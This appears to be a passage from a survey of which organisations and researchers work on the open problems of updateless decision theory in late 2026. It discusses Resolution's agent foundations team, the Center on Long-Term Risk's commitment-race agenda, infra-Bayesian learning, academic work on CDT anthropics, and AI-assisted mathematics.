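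Even if funding for agent foundations increases, UDT may not get much of it. In November 2023, the participants in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* were already using the term to cover more than the "old-school MIRI-type" of research, which drew on fields such as decision theory. A new grant or team with "agent foundations" in its name may therefore have nothing to do with updatelessness.

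## Who works on each problem at the end of 2026

Agent foundations covers so many subjects that each of UDT's problems needs a separate check. A problem has an institutional home if an organisation pays people to work on it and has named it in plans or output published since June 2024, when MIRI closed its agent foundations team. Employing somebody who used to work on the problem isn't enough.

This test can miss work, because researchers often pursue questions that no plan mentions. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) uses only public information and concedes that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Several of UDT's problems are hard to state, so surveys are especially likely to overlook work on them. "None found" in the table means that no organisation appears to have taken on the problem publicly, though somebody may still be working on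 it.

| Problem | Closest paid work | Do current plans name it? | Institutional home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical updatelessness | Resolution employs Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant | No | None found |
| Choice of prior | The Center on Long-Term Risk has considered encouraging AIs to think about open-minded decision theory | Only in passing | None found |
| Learning | Kosoy's research group | Learning is central to its programme, but UDT may not be | Partial |
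| Commitment races | The Center on Long-Term Risk | Yes, mainly as a reason to study safe Pareto improvements | Yes |
| Tiling | Resolution | Indirectly, through a project on trust | Probably |

### Resolution and its Agent Foundations team

Resolution is a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads the research. The founders argue that AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear, and that this gives no principled reason to expect a system that behaves well in tests to behave well elsewhere. They want to find such reasons by pursuing many lines of theory and experiment at once, using AI for much of the work.

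Resolution has far more money than agent foundations research has usually had. It announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Of this, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The base grant is about 90 times the $1.18 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 for four recipients in or near agent foundations. But it has to pay for the whole organisation. Resolution was approaching 30 staff within a couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, and hopes to have 40 to 80 within two years.

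Agent foundations is a small part of Resolution's research. The launch announcement lists it under game theory, next to mechanism design and open-source game theory, which studies games between programs that can read each other's code. Research directors have substantial control over what their teams study and whom they hire, so the agent foundations researchers may be free to pursue problems that their colleagues consider remote.

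The team consists of Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. As Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, explains, they intend to continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team and will soon recruit more experienced researchers. They have three projects under way:

- understanding concepts, building on earlier work called Condensation
- trust and legitimacy, which is related to *Understanding Trust*, the paper containing the tiling theorems
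- better foundations for game theory

Tiling is therefore the problem that Resolution is most likely to work on. The game theory project might include work on commitment races, but the announcement doesn't say so. The announcement mentions UDT only in a footnote listing earlier work that the team wants to build on. It doesn't mention logical updatelessness or the choice of prior.

The team may end up working on these problems anyway. A tiling theorem for an agent with limited time to think would need a logical inductor that supports UDT, and nobody has one. So researchers who want to know when a realistic agent would trust its successor will have to work on logical updatelessness or find a way around it. Gillen also expects the team to do "plenty of exploration" beyond the listed projects.

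Gillen doubts that the work will be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence. MIRI's leaders reasoned similarly when they closed their team. Gillen still concludes that adding to what people know about alignment is worthwhile. Gillen also worried that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research might help make AI generally more capable. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will avoid this, but the team doesn't want joining to count as endorsing everything else at Resolution.

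There is no sign yet of a later plan or paper on updatelessness from the team. That is weak evidence of its priorities, because the team is about three months old. Resolution has published research since September, but the main example is about learning theory.

### Commitment races at the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk divides most of its research between experiments on the personalities that language models pick up in training and work on safe Pareto improvements. Anthony DiGiovanni leads the second agenda.

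DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* opens with a commitment race. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. Promising to back down if the demands clash may not help, because each may fear that the other will exploit the promise.

The agenda mainly aims to make such clashes less harmful. DiGiovanni says the general dynamics of commitment races may be hard to influence reliably. A footnote sets aside the question of whether UDT makes commitments unnecessary, and treats a resolution to follow UDT as one more commitment. The agenda therefore covers commitment races, but it isn't clear that anyone is working on the narrower question of whether updateless reasoning makes them worse.

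Some of the planned theory concerns the race itself. The existing proof that agents will want to renegotiate assumes they choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni hopes to extend it to agents that can announce a commitment early to influence the others, and reports that the core argument doesn't seem to need that assumption.

Another question is how to stop the prospect of renegotiation from encouraging agents to demand more. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part in the renegotiation. Foreknowledge independence means that the agent also makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't take part.

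An agent can meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose it demands 60% whatever its counterpart does, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that renegotiation was impossible. Once the demand is fixed, the counterpart loses nothing by taking part, but the possibility of renegotiation has already raised the demand. DiGiovanni hasn't settled whether the second condition matters. If it does, developers may have to give an AI a surrogate goal before it makes any other decisions about bargaining.

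Work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) depends on few people. In its summer update, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes progress as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". Only one of its eight summer fellows was working on SPIs, and the center planned a four-week course in August partly to find people to hire. The agenda is continuing, since the center lists "2027 SPI agenda plans" at the top of its research for 2026.

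The Center on Long-Term Risk once planned broader work on decision theory. Its 2020 agenda, published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, had a section on the foundations of rational agency. The center still counts that agenda as an influence, but neither of its current agendas is about this subject. The closest it has come recently to a plan for choosing a prior is a remark in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that it might combine its proposals to AI companies with "getting AIs to think about open-minded decision theory". That could make AIs more careful about early commitments, but they would still have to work out which prior to adopt.

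### Learning and the choice of prior

Vanessa Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), was one of four recipients in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations. Its research programme is the most obvious place to work on the conflict between updatelessness and learning, because infra-Bayesian agents can learn and still keep to the plans they would have made at the start. It is unclear whether CORAL's present plans include UDT itself. Diffractor's series on the subject had stopped halfway by December 2025.

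Researchers have moved from proving theorems about infra-Bayesian agents to programming them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a list of candidate policies, some of which choose actions at random. At each step, like other infra-Bayesian agents, it selects the policy with the best worst case and uses it to pick an action. It passes both the policy and the action to the environment, then updates its beliefs on what it observes.

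The environment receives the agent's policy, so it can reward or punish the agent for what the agent was disposed to do, as Omega does. Researchers can therefore test the theory on Newcomblike problems.

The agent can find only policies that are on its list. In Diffractor's example of the monster, the best policy is to fight with probability 1/4. If the list contained only the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, the most the agent could expect would be 1/2 instead of 9/16. The procedure also updates only on observations from the environment, so it doesn't address logical updatelessness.

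*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls a prior coupled if the agent's policy and its environment are not independent under it. The Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to possibilities that short programs can generate, is always coupled. An agent with this prior can therefore learn something about its environment from its own policy.

UDT needs some link like this, because an agent that considered its policy and environment unrelated would have no reason to think Omega had predicted it. But a coupled prior may still contain the wrong links. The theorem also doesn't determine how early the agent should fix its prior or which mathematical facts the prior should contain. The paper is about learning among several agents, not updatelessness.

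The UK's Alignment Project might support relevant work too. It chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in its first round, and its partners have made £27 million available, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, includes "memory design", the study of AI systems that deliberately forget. An updateless agent faces a related choice about what to ignore, but Bergemann and Morris are looking for tools that help people govern AI. The announcement describes only three of the projects, none of which is about UDT, so it is unclear whether any of the others are.

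Individuals still think about the choice of prior. Demski was editing the LessWrong page on open-minded updatelessness in May 2026, a few months before joining Resolution. But no organisation appears to say in its published plans that it pays people to solve the problem.

### Academic work on following the best plan

Academic researchers study some of the same questions under different names. Vincent Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. In a Future of Life Institute profile, he says the lab aims to create foundations of game theory suited to advanced AI agents, with a focus on cooperation.

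The Cooperative AI Foundation gave FOCAL $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 and announced that the Center on Emerging Risk Research would provide another $3 million. The foundation's list of grants dates from December 2024, so it doesn't show who has funded the lab since. FOCAL's staff may also have changed. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists Caspar Oesterheld as the lab's assistant director, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026) places him at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

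Some academic work comes close to UDT. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) could end up doing what it would have planned at the start, which is essentially the policy that UDT 1.1 would choose. They try to achieve this by changing the agent's beliefs about where it is while keeping CDT as its decision rule.

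Their first example is Newcomb's problem with a closed box, which holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected the agent to leave a visible $1,000 behind. CDT normally recommends taking both the box and the $1,000, because the choice can't change what is already inside. But suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent. The agent then can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. If it gives each a probability of 1/2, taking only the closed box is better by

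0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

because in the simulation its choice *causes* the predictor to fill the box.

The agent also needs the right way to assign probabilities to which copy it might be. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent. There is then one copy of the agent on heads and two on tails, one real and one simulated. "Thirding" gives each of the three copies a probability of 1/3. "Halfing" keeps heads at 1/2 and gives each of the two copies on tails 1/4.

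With the usual prizes both methods recommend taking only the closed box. They come apart if the large prize is only $2,500. Planning in advance, the agent should take only the closed box, since this raises its chance of winning the prize by half and costs $1,000, for a net gain of $250. Thirding agrees and halfing doesn't:

thirding: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $167

halfing: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

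Counterfactual mugging works the same way if Omega simulates the agent when the coin lands tails. An agent that sees heads may be the real one, about to lose $100, or a simulation that Omega is showing heads, in which case paying wins $1,000. Thirding gives each a probability of 1/2, so paying is worth $450, the same value UDT assigns. The agent has updated on everything it knows, and it pays because seeing heads doesn't prove that the coin landed heads.

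Cooper and colleagues extend this method to predictors and lookalikes that don't literally run simulations. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Theodora has to decide twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

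1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times for each of her two decisions, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Since there are six simulations, Dorothea should assign a probability of only 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. Three policies are then stable, meaning that if Dorothea expected to follow one of them, she would see no gain in departing from it.

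| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 |

The third is the best policy available, so CDT can reach the plan that Dorothea would have made in advance. But CDT also permits the second, which is the worst possible policy. UDT 1.0 has a similar weakness when it presses the red button twice. The result shows only that a causal agent could follow the best plan without being irrational by its own standards.

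Cooper and colleagues prove that some version of the method works whenever the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. The method can fail when that behaviour jumps suddenly, as with a predictor that rewards only agents at least 90% likely to cooperate. For some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory about one's own location always permits the best plan.

The method also takes the problem's initial probabilities as given, so it doesn't help to choose a prior. When the problem depends on a digit of pi, the method has the same difficulty as Nesov's proposal, because Omega would have to tamper consistently with the simulated agent's arithmetic.

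### Whether AI can make up for the shortage of people

Because so few researchers work on these problems, AI might contribute more than further hiring would. Resolution's founders cite the recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, as a sign that AI systems can now do serious mathematical research.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution has since used AI to produce a computer-checked proof of Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which matters for Resolution's work on learning theory. A researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan, then left another agent to coordinate the work. In about a week, the agents wrote some 600,000 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, at a cost of roughly $135,000.

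But mathematicians already knew what the theorem stated and how to prove it. Some problems close to UDT are equally well defined. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes one involving FairBot, a program that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Their proof system can prove that they would cooperate if a proof of their cooperation existed, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove that they cooperate.

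A real program can't search through proofs of unlimited length. Andrew Critch showed that two FairBots that search only proofs up to some length k still cooperate if k is large enough. Levine asks how large k has to be for a particular proof system. The answer is a number, and a computer could check the proof. Duclaux and colleagues have already built a system that automatically writes Lean proofs that pairs of such programs cooperate.

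Most of UDT's problems lack a precise statement that an AI could try to prove. For example, nobody has written down a condition that a prior must meet to count as the right one. Resolution remarks that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions!" Its founders think that machines can eventually learn to make such choices, but at the launch they judged that the best human researchers were still better at it.

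A correct proof can be of no use if it relies on a poor definition. Levine imagines a tool that proves a weaker statement than its user had in mind. This could easily happen with UDT. An AI asked to find prices that satisfy the four rules in Eisenstat's Bayesian Logical Induction could return the degenerate solution, which meets every rule but is useless to an updateless agent.

The same difficulty affects work on bargaining. DiGiovanni found that the models available when the agenda came out helped with some tasks but were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. Newer models may well do better, but DiGiovanni expects it to remain hard to tell which tasks to trust them with, because nobody can quickly check whether a conceptual argument is right. The Center on Long-Term Risk is therefore building a benchmark whose tasks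 include reproducing the center's unpublished results and finding errors in theoretical claims.

AI could still help people choose definitions by quickly working out what each candidate implies. If a researcher proposes a new constraint on large sentences, an AI could look for degenerate solutions that the constraint fails to rule out. The researcher could then revise the constraint, perhaps many times in a day. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to try using AI in this or other ways, though Gillen is unsure how much it will help.

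This kind of trial and error requires people to recognise a bad result. They can do this for tiling, where an agent that spends resources to restrict its successor has plainly failed to trust it. This is much harder for the choice of prior. If an AI proposed a prior that led an agent to keep paying Omega over a digit it had computed long ago, some researchers would count that as a success and others as a reason to reject the prior.
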